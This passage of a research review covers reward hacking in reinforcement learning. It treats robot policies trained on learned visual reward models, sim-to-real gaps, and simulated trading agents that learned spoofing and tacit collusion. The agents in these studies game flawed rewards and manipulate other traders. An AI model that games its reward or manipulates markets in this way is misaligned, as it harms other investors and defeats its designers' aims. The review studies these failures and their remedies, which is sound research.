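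Training took two to three times as much computation, and the agent seems to have avoided the traps largely by not doing the task. In the large grid, a direct walk to the goal would earn more than 8, but the agent averaged 1.23. In the smaller grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly what it would get by wandering for all 40 steps without reaching anything. The study gives no separate results for a sound reward, so the size of these drawbacks in ordinary use is unknown.

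Shihab and colleagues measured that trade-off more directly. Rebalancing the reward's terms cut hacking by 32.4% and performance by 3.2%. Training against an adversary cut hacking by 47.8% and performance by 8.4%, and combining four techniques cut them by 54.6% and 9.1%. They expect worse trade-offs outside simulation, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors.

Liu and colleagues tested their robust method, which assumes only that the proxy and true rewards have a certain correlation, on three of Pan and colleagues' tasks. They compared it with Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which penalizes a policy for visiting different situations from the base policy. In the traffic task, the base policy had a true return of −1,004. The penalty raised this to −666 and the robust method raised it to −750, about a quarter less improvement. But under the worst true reward that fits the assumed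 correlation, the robust policy scored −268, compared with about −19,600 for the policy trained with the penalty.

In the epidemic task, the penalty produced a policy slightly worse than the base policy (−12.84 against −12.01), while the robust method reached −11.01. Both methods use a second network to estimate how far the policy has strayed. Training that network more thoroughly gave the older penalty method most of the same gain, bringing it to −11.06. In the glucose task, the two methods were nearly equal.

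The robust method is very sensitive to the correlation the user assumes. In the traffic experiment, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 gave a policy better than the base policy. They chose 0.3 because it had the best worst-case score, which a user can estimate without knowing the true reward.

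## Robot policies trained on learned visual rewards

In the experiments above, researchers knew the flaw in each reward because they had put it there. A reward model that scores camera images has unintended flaws that its designers may not know about. Robotics researchers use such models because a real robot often can't measure the quantities a hand-written reward uses. A simulator can report that a drawer is 54 millimetres open, but a real robot usually has to estimate this from camera images.

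Rewarding a robot usually requires either a person to label every attempt or engineers to write a complicated reward and tune it by trial and error, according to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026). A vision-language model can instead score an attempt by comparing a video of it with an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", so one model can serve many tasks.

General-purpose vision-language models often make too many mistakes to supply rewards for training robots. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on scores from such a model earned increasing predicted reward on an assembly task but never completed it. The model often marked the task as successful too early, much as the human judges did when a robot hand hovered in front of the camera.

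### How RoboReward and Robometer learn to score

The main obstacle to training a better reward model is a shortage of failed examples. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about a million robot demonstrations, consists almost entirely of successes. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures from successful videos. They paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with a different instruction, such as cleaning the pot, and gave it a low score. They also cut successful videos short and added RoboArena, a set of real robot trials that people had scored.

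This gave 45,072 training examples with scores from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). Lee and colleagues used them to fine-tune two vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Without the manufactured failures in the training data, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 test videos with human-checked scores, the lowest of 22 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, from 2025, had an error of 0.69. RoboReward's accuracy varied, and its error was 1.39 on videos of one two-armed robot.

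Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, using different sources of reward. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training with RoboReward clearly improved the starting policy. It led to five fewer successes than training with human rewards on one task and two fewer on the other, but these differences could be due to chance.

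In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. They conclude that accuracy on held-out videos is a good guide to a model's usefulness. That may be true on average, but Fluri and colleagues proved that a reward model with low error can still produce a policy with high regret.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model that scores every frame instead of the whole attempt. It labels progress by time, so the frame halfway through a successful demonstration counts as 50% complete. Time is a rough measure of progress, since a robot can pause or make a detour. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also uses time as the label, and its model's estimates were wrong by 0.30 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.27 if the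 labels were evenly spread. Training on the model's estimates still improved policies in simulation.

Time labels don't work for failed attempts, so Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. Some pairs contain a successful attempt and a failed one. In others, part of a video runs backwards, so the robot seems to undo its work. The training set has over a million videos and covers 21 kinds of robot.

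On 976 videos from scenes absent from its training data, the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts had a correlation of 0.64 with the correct order, compared with 0.50 for the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward. A version trained only on progress reached 0.31, so also training on comparisons helped a great deal.

On a real robot, training with Robometer raised success on one task from 20% to 85%, while training with RoboReward reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

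### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that Robometer makes a similar mistake, and that training a policy on Robometer's scores can make the policy's errors more common even while its success rate rises.

In their main experiment, a simulated robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. In a *wrong-object failure*, the robot fails the task but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. Robometer scores eight camera frames from each attempt. Luo and colleagues counted outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer does not receive.

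They took a policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it on Robometer's scores in five runs. As a control, they fine-tuned the same policy by the same method, with the middle drawer's true opening as the reward. The simulation figures below come from 512 attempts per policy. The robot figures come from 120 trials per row on a real arm, using policies trained only in simulation.

| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong object, robot |
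|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points, and both rose in all five runs. Training with the true opening as the reward raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-object failures. Only the reward differed between the two groups, so the Robometer reward must have caused the extra wrong-object failures.

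Three runs with the larger RoboReward model showed a pattern similar to Robometer's, with success rising by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. Liang and colleagues' own training recipe, which ends an attempt once Robometer predicts success with high confidence, did no better. In a related set of drawer attempts, the recipe's success test accepted 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of real successes.

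On the real robot, wrong-object failures were 14.2 percentage points more common with the Robometer policies than with the control policies (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0). The evidence that the Robometer policies also succeeded more often than the starting policy is weaker, because the rise in success rate from 10.8% to 17.5% in 120 trials could be chance.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Robometer passed both checks an engineer would normally run: the reward model scored successes higher than failures, and the policy succeeded more often as training went on.

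On the starting policy's attempts, a random success had an 85.0% chance of scoring higher than a random failure, where guessing would give 50%. But against wrong-object failures alone, the chance was only 53.9%. The overall figure is an average over the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common they are. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

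The other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, were easy to recognise and carried most of the weight in the average, so the overall figure would still have been about 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's scores therefore depended on the type of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

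The success rate rose because training made every high-scoring outcome more common. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy, a standard measure of how much its behaviour has changed. The best policy then gives each possible attempt $\tau$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(\tau)$ is its probability under the starting policy, $r(\tau)$ is its reward, and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger change. An outcome $c$ that began with a share $p_0(c)$ of all attempts ends with

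$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

For example, let $\beta = 0.5$ and give every attempt with the same outcome the same score:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | $e^{\text{score}/0.5}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 41% |

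Successes score higher than wrong-object failures here, but both score well above the average of 0.38, so their shares grow and the share of other failures shrinks. At $\beta = 0.1$, successes would make up about 66%, wrong-object failures 33% and other failures 1%.

Luo and colleagues saw this replacement directly in five runs that started from a different policy. They compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

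The formula is only approximate for a network whose weights can all change, because training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the reward gained in training, which gave a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

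In practice, attempts with the same outcome also receive different scores, so the highest-scoring attempts matter most under strong optimisation. In a restricted version of the drawer task, training could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steered an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, a drop that an engineer would notice.

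### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so engineers can apply it before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt by outcome and score it with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they could replace, training should make those failures more common. For the drawer, the averages were 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts.

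Luo and colleagues tested such predictions on a second task, in which the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so training could favour one position over the other but could not easily favour one cube. A stack with the decoy therefore took the place of a stack with the right cube. With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer gave these average scores:

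| Cube stacked | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Right cube | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Position affected the score more than the choice of cube did. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks only when the decoy was in the second position. In that arrangement, it raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. As predicted, training on Robometer also eliminated wrong stacks when the cubes were swapped and in a third arrangement that mixed nearly red and blue decoys. This is strong evidence for the position explanation, because a general tendency of Robometer to favour decoys would have increased wrong stacks in all three arrangements.

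The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

But the user has to know which attempts a failure can replace. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer would have given a false alarm. Someone must also anticipate the failure and label it. A check for wrong objects would miss a policy that opens the right drawer so hard that it breaks. The nine studies cover only two tasks, both with an obvious wrong object.

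### Re-rendering the scene

Training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures, so the reward has to change. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues use the simulator to return every object except the requested one to its starting position. They then render the camera frames again and give these to Robometer. An attempt that opened the upper drawer now looks like one that opened nothing. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes barely changed.

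Policies trained on this reward did about as well as those trained on the true drawer opening. Success rose by 14.1 points, with no clear change in wrong-object failures. On the real robot, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, these failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

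Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved more than a millimetre, failed on the drawer task. Another drawer moved that far in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, and training on this rule cut the successes to 25.

The repair works only where a computer can reset and redraw the scene, so it suits training in simulation but not directly on a real robot. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the redrawn scene given to Robometer would still show the vase standing.

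### From simulation to a real robot

Luo and colleagues matched their real cabinet and cameras to the simulated ones, and wrong-object failures transferred to the real robot more consistently than successes did. These failures made up about a quarter of the Robometer policies' attempts in both settings, while the success rate fell from about 27% in simulation to 17.5% on the robot.

Many policies lose far more when they move from simulation to hardware. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, ran the same trained networks in simulation and on a low-cost arm, with objects in 45 matched layouts. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a surgical retractor from a surgeon. *R2S-EGO* (2026) compares two ways of reconstructing a real scene to train a humanoid robot on a task with a chair. Hickok's learned policies and the surgical robot learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but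 they face the same difference between simulation and hardware.

| Study | Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| Hickok | GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| *SimRetract* | Full system | 94% | 90% |
| *SimRetract* | Without a mask marking the instrument | 88% | 22% |
| *R2S-EGO* | Older scene reconstruction | 87% | 10% |
| *R2S-EGO* | Improved scene reconstruction | 98% | 83% |

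Simulation overestimated the success of all five systems that Hickok tested, by 9 to 31 points, but ranked them correctly. It may be more useful for choosing between policies than for predicting how well one will work. The surgical robot's results are a reason not to rely on it too much even for choosing, because removing the mask lowered success by only 6 points in simulation but by 68 points on the real robot.

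Small physical differences between simulation and reality can have large effects. Hickok's real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily pushed it out of place. Tasks that depend on precise contact are especially difficult. In *CoRMA* (2026), an existing assembly method was almost perfect at meshing gears and inserting pegs in simulation, but on the real robot it succeeded only 25.0% and 12.5% of the time, respectively.

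Reinforcement learning can widen the gap by exploiting the simulator's errors. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand in simulation to push a ball. Without constraints, it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that worked only in the simulator's contact physics.

Their remedy starts with a policy trained on real demonstrations and restricts training in simulation to choosing among actions the policy could already produce, apart from small corrections. Across eight real tasks, this raised average success from 37.8% to 89.9%, while the best alternative reached 59.5%. The method can't supply skills that the demonstrations lack. A policy that had learned to pinch bottles could learn to pick up a carrot, but one that had learned only to grasp cups could not.

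The most common remedy is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator during training, for example by changing the lighting, textures, or physical properties such as mass and friction. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that the aim is to train on a range of conditions wide enough to include the real world. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) credits this approach with some well-known successes, including a robot hand that learned in simulation to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube.

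Randomising the wrong things does not help much. The same review describes a four-legged robot for which varying the physics was not enough, so its engineers had to build a better model of its motors first and then randomised only what remained uncertain. Motors and thrusters can also cause failures outside the laboratory. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) reports 210 simulated and 210 matched field trials of a boat that collects floating waste. The boat reached every goal in 23 of 28 sets of trials, and the other five all involved disturbances to how it carried out its commands.

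*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) notes that excessive randomisation can also hinder transfer. Randomisation does not guarantee safety either. *SPiDR* (2025) constructs an example in which the policy that training selects breaks a safety limit in the real environment, however close every simulated version is to reality.

Randomisation changes the environment but not the reward, so varying the drawers' weight and the lighting would not by itself stop Robometer from scoring the upper drawer almost as highly as the middle one.

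## Trading agents in simulated markets

In a simulated market, other traders respond to a trading policy's orders, whereas recorded prices stay the same whatever the policy does. A policy can therefore learn to profit by influencing those traders. Researchers have used simulated markets to study manipulation and coordination among trading agents. *AI Finds A Way* has no case reports of either.

### Learning to spoof

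An exchange keeps an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, which shows how many shares traders want to trade at each price. Traders can cancel these offers. *Spoofing* means placing offers with the intention of cancelling them, usually to give a false impression of supply or demand. For example, a trader who owns shares can place large offers to buy just below the highest bid. Others see the apparent demand and raise their bids, and the trader then sells the shares and cancels the offers. US law bans spoofing, and one case ended in a $920 million settlement in 2020.

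*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents spoofing as a move on a small grid. Each cell is a level of portfolio growth, one cell is blocked because nobody will trade, and spoofing shifts the block elsewhere. The model can show when spoofing is the best strategy, but it assumes that spoofing works.

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) placed a Q-learning agent in a simulated order book with about a thousand other traders. Ten of these were fast traders that predicted short-term price movements from the book, so false offers could mislead them. The agent stored its values in a table instead of a neural network. It could buy at once, place offers just below the current price, sell, cancel or replace its offers, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit from each sale of its shares, minus a small cost for each message to the exchange.

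Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing, using sequences of 20 orders and cancellations from a hand-written spoofer and from the other traders. On about 520,000 new sequences, the network missed one case of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms. It gave the learning agent's behaviour an average score of 0.755 out of 1. Like the hand-written spoofer, the agent made most of its money from the fast traders. Byrd concluded that the agent had discovered spoofing by itself.

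To discourage this, Byrd multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by $1-\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the recogniser's score. A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. A second method left the reward unchanged but made the agent less likely to choose actions that would raise the score.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Recogniser's score | Fast traders' average daily result |
|---|---|---|---|
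| Unable to place or cancel waiting offers | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Free to use every action | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Spoofing actions made less likely | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The guided agents gave up about two-thirds of the spoofing profit. But they still earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the fast traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them as to that agent. Some of this profit may come from manipulation that the recogniser misses. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour the recogniser detects, and the recogniser learned from variations of a single hand-written strategy. As with Robometer, high accuracy on test data does not guarantee a sound reward.

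A deep network can also learn to manipulate another trader through social media. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent control over the tone of posts that a language model wrote for it. Another simulated trader bought or sold according to the sentiment of such posts. The first agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value, and it learned to increase its profit by manipulating the posts' sentiment.

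In both experiments, profit was a poor proxy for the true objective, which was to profit legally. Byrd's simulated traders were easy to mislead and kept following the same rules when they lost money, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to what manipulation would earn in a real market.

### Profits above the competitive level

Trading agents can also gain at other investors' expense by holding back from competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a market with two or more speculators who know an asset's true value. Noise traders buy and sell at random. *Information-insensitive investors* ignore news about the asset. They buy when its price is below its long-run average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise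 traders.

Suppose the asset is worth $d$ more than its average value, and each unit bought raises the price by $\lambda$. Two speculators who buy $X$ units in total make a joint profit of

$$(d - \lambda X)X.$$

A cartel would buy $d/(2\lambda)$ units and earn $d^2/(4\lambda)$. In competition, each speculator ignores how much its orders cost the other and buys $d/(3\lambda)$, for a joint profit of $2d^2/(9\lambda)$. The cartel earns 12.5% more than the two competing speculators combined by buying a quarter less.

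Dou and colleagues measure where the agents' average profit $\pi^C$ falls between the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the cartel profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta^C = \frac{\pi^C - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

It is 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel.

Each speculator used Q-learning with a table of about 46,500 values. It observed the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, then chose one of 15 order sizes. The agents could not communicate, and each agent's reward was its own profit. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, each lasting until no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods. They found two ways that profits stayed above the competitive level.

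**Price triggers.** When noise was low and information-insensitive investors were important, $\Delta^C$ averaged about 0.75, which corresponds to profits about 10% above the competitive level. The agents traded cautiously after a normal price but heavily after an unusually large price movement. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more heavily for a single period, that agent gained at the other's expense. In the next period both traded heavily and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' observations, $\Delta^C$ fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the agents' response to prices had kept profits high.

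The agents can learn this pattern without reasoning about each other. Early in training, when the other agent acts at random, heavy trading looks best in every state. Once both trade heavily, large price movements become common and profits drop, so the table's values for the states that follow such movements fall. Because heavy trading in a calm state now leads to one of these low-value states, its value falls below that of cautious trading. The agents then start trading cautiously in calm states but keep trading heavily after large movements.

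When noise was high, an agent's profit depended largely on luck, especially for large orders. If a heavy trade lost money, the agent lowered its estimate of that action's value and stopped choosing it, so the estimate stayed too low. After a lucky result, the agent repeated the action and corrected its estimate. Over time, this learning bias led both agents to discard heavy trading too early and settle on cautious strategies. When the researchers forced one agent to deviate, the other did not respond.

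The strength of the information-insensitive investors' response to prices is $\xi$, and the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders is $\sigma_u$.

| $\xi$ | $\sigma_u$ | What kept profits high | Response to a forced deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1 | Price triggers | Both agents trade heavily |
| 500 | 100 | Learning bias | None |
| 5 | 0.1 or 100 | Learning bias | None |

At $\xi = 500$, price triggers dominated up to a $\sigma_u$ of about 2.7 and the learning bias dominated from about 20. The effect of noise on prices partly explains this. Each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002, so noise typically moves the price by 0.0002 when $\sigma_u = 0.1$ and by 0.2 when $\sigma_u = 100$. For an asset worth 1 more than average, the cartel's price differs from the competitive price by about 0.17, which is visible at the lower noise level but hidden at the higher one. At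 $\xi = 5$, the market maker relies more on orders to infer the asset's value. Speculators then have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, so prices reveal little about any one trader's orders.

The learning bias depends partly on the learning rate. In the noisy market, lowering both agents' rate from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced $\Delta^C$ from about 0.7 to 0.2, because the agents averaged over more past results. When one agent used 0.001 and the other 0.1, the agent with the lower rate had a $\Delta^C$ of about 1.2, and the other had only 0.1. A firm would therefore gain by improving its algorithm, which should weaken this source of high profits. Dou and colleagues reply that agents allowed to choose their own learning rates settled on high ones, which kept their joint profits high.

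### Collusion without an agreement

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, usually with a suggestion of wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues say their agents have no agreement, communication or intent. Brown asks how there can then be a secret agreement or any wrongdoing.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. To count as colluding, agents must earn more than the competitive profit, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. The economic harm does not depend on intent. When the agents held back, prices contained less information, other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price, and mispricing grew. Laws that require evidence of an agreement or communication could fail to cover this behaviour.

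Brown's objection is stronger against the learning bias than against price triggers. Two traders who are both too timid would satisfy the behavioural definition, even though neither does anything to keep the other timid. Their algorithms have failed to find the policy that earns the most, much like Jueng's agents that fell into a nearby pit. With price triggers, a deviation leads to a costly response, as it would in a human cartel. Spoofing raises a similar legal problem because US law defines it by the intent to cancel an order. Byrd suggested in 2022 that an agent's accidental spoofing might not count as a violation.

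### From tables to deep networks

Two later studies tested deep networks in a different game, in which two traders must each sell 100 shares over ten periods and every sale lowers the price for both. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) uses a setting in which the traders do best together by each selling ten shares per period, which costs each trader 13 in lost sale value. When they compete, each tries to sell before the other pushes the price down. Each then sells about 19 shares in the first period and about 4 in the last, at a cost of about 13.7.

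Deep Q-networks that received only the current price, their remaining shares and the time stayed close to the competitive cost. Networks that also received past prices and their own past trades reached lower costs much more often. As in Dou and colleagues' experiment, the agents needed a record of past prices to get reliably below the competitive cost. Designing the network to give more weight to the current price did not have the same effect.

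In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) tested whether one trading agent would punish another for departing from its learned strategy. They trained ten pairs of agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. The agents had access to past prices and their own trades, and all ten pairs had trading costs below the competitive level. They then forced one trader to begin with a different sale that would have been profitable if the second trader had not reacted. The second trader responded by selling slightly faster in periods 2 to 5. In all 10,000 tests, this response cost the first trader more than it had gained. Other schedules would have been better for the second trader and less harmful to the first, so the response was not just the second trader's most profitable reaction.

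This is good evidence that deep networks can learn to punish deviations. But the extra sales were tiny, roughly a tenth of a share per period at most, and the market had almost no random price movement to hide them. Koulouris and Campajola leave stronger noise and more traders to future work. Neither study tested the learning bias, which may work differently in a neural network because updating one action's estimate also changes the others.

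### A correct reward that PPO failed to maximise

Deep networks can also fail to learn a profitable strategy when the reward is correct. Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, trained PPO in a game for which mathematicians had already worked out the best policy. A broker takes orders from a well-informed trader and from ordinary clients, and must decide how fast to trade in the open market to offset those orders. Trading fast is expensive, while trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes. The known policy gives the best trading rate in every situation, so the researchers could measure each of PPO's errors directly.

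Without orders from ordinary clients, a simple PPO network came fairly close to the known solution, with a typical error of 5.5 on a scale of trading rates from −100 to 100. With random client orders, the error rose to 20.4 and the average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the known solution. A network with memory did even worse, with an average payoff of −39.19.

Wong and Campajola ruled out several explanations. They proved that the reward at each step adds up to the broker's true objective, apart from price changes that average zero, and checked the calculation numerically. Dividing the game into 5,000 steps introduced negligible error. When they trained the simple network directly on the correct actions, its error was only about 2, so it could represent a good policy. They ran that last check only without client orders, so it is weaker evidence about the harder game.

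They then examined PPO's *critic*, a second network that estimates the future reward from each situation and that PPO uses to evaluate its actions. The critic's estimates distinguished favourable situations from unfavourable ones. But for two trading rates 20 units apart in the same situation, they ranked the pair correctly in only 51.7% of 120 comparisons, about the same as guessing. Each action lasts for only one of 5,000 steps, so later events can easily obscure its effect. Poor ranking of nearby actions is a plausible cause of the failure, though the experiment did not isolate it.

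Potential-based shaping raised the average payoff by only 1.57 (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14) and helped in just three of five runs, even though the researchers could use the exact value of each situation as its potential. Shaping also made the reward at each step about 75% more variable. Multiplying the original reward by 100 lowered the payoff in every run, although it leaves the best policy unchanged.

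The remedy that helped was to keep the known solution fixed and let PPO learn only a small adjustment to it. Wong and Campajola tested this at the original trading cost and at two changed costs, for which the old solution was no longer optimal. When the cost was halved, the adjustment raised the payoff in all five runs, from 0.296 to 0.302 on average. The best possible payoff was 0.530, so PPO closed only 2.22% of the gap. The adjustment made no reliable improvement when the cost stayed the same or rose by half.

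Most of the benefit came from starting with a good policy, and no such policy is available in markets too complex to solve. A developer can still test a learning algorithm on a solved market first. If the algorithm fails there despite a correct reward, a poor result in a harder market is weak evidence that the reward is wrong.

### How far the results apply to real markets

Researchers can use simulated markets, like experiments with planted flaws, to test causes, as Dou and colleagues did by removing the previous price. But simulations can't show how common the same behaviour is among real trading firms. Dou and colleagues describe their work as qualitative and a proof of concept.

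Their agents also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade per second during a 6.5-hour trading day, that would take about three to 8,500 years. Trading faster would shorten this. Firms can also train agents in simulation, but agents trained separately may not coordinate when they meet in a real market. The mix of traders and the amount of noise there would also keep changing while the agents learned.

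Using real data only partly solves the problem. Byrd's social media experiment replayed every recorded Nasdaq order for selected stocks, which gave it a realistic order book. But the people who placed those orders could not react to the new agent, so only the simulated traders could respond to its posts. Evidence of price triggers in a real market would require records that link each trader's orders over time, but public order data are anonymous.

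## Trading agents tested on past prices

Most trading research replays recorded prices to avoid the problem of other traders' reactions. An agent can easily practise on the same ten years of prices thousands of times. But a high return in a backtest can come from market risk, an accounting error or luck as well as from skill.

### Rewards for profit and risk

Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay (2024), in *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance*, reviewed 167 publications from 1996 to 2022 and found that most used rewards based on profit. Risk-adjusted measures, such as the Sharpe ratio, were the second most common.

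In a rising market, a policy can earn a high profit just by holding stocks that swing more than the market. *Beta* measures how much a portfolio tends to move with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 1.24 tends to gain or lose 1.24% when the market gains or loses 1%. *Alpha* is the average return that beta does not explain. Wang and Zhang (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading*, trained five algorithms on US stocks with profit as the reward. One of them, A2C, returned 20.5% a year in the test but had a beta of 1.02 and an alpha of −0.03, so the market's rise accounts for all of its gain.

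To reward the Sharpe ratio at every step, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses the *differential Sharpe ratio*, which estimates how much the latest return changes the ratio. The program keeps a running average $A$ of past returns and a running average $B$ of their squares. The reward for a new return $R$ is

$$D = \frac{B(R - A) - \tfrac{1}{2}A(R^2 - B)}{(B - A^2)^{3/2}}.$$

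This formula counts large gains as risk. If returns average 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 1%, the reward peaks at a daily gain of about 10% and turns negative above about 20%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also tries a reward that divides the average return by the size of the losses alone, which removes this penalty.

Neither reward can penalise a crash that is missing from the training data. Suppose a strategy earns 1% in 49 months out of 50 and loses 60% in the remaining month. It loses 0.22% a month on average, but 48% of three-year periods contain no crash, and in those periods the strategy looks almost risk-free.

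Trading costs also need the right weight in the reward. If they are set too low in training, the policy learns to trade on tiny price movements. If they are set too high, it may buy once and never trade again, which earns roughly the market's return.

### An 11-part reward for currency trading

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) combines 11 terms in a reward for trading euros against dollars. Profit after costs has a weight of 1, and holding a profitable position earns a small bonus. The other nine terms penalize volatility, falls from a previous peak, trading costs, frequent trading, adding to winning positions, adding to losing positions, heavy borrowing, forced liquidation and invalid orders.

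The profit term already subtracts trading costs, so the cost penalty counts them a second time. The penalty for forced liquidation has a weight of 2, but the program limits the total reward at each step to between −1 and 1, which may remove much of its effect.

Saidd did not remove terms one at a time. The experiment began with profit alone and switched on more terms in stages, with one trained agent per stage:

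| Stage | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall from a peak | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 27.8% | 0.41 | 10.5% | 1,593 |
| 2 | 12.2% | 0.24 | 8.6% | 1,742 |
| 3 | 41.2% | 0.64 | 5.4% | 1,489 |
| 4 | 43.2% | 0.69 | 5.7% | 1,344 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 0.59 | 4.1% | 1,350 |
| 6 | 24.6% | 0.41 | 7.7% | 1,200 |
| 7 (all 11 terms) | 57.1% | 0.77 | 2.3% | 1,157 |

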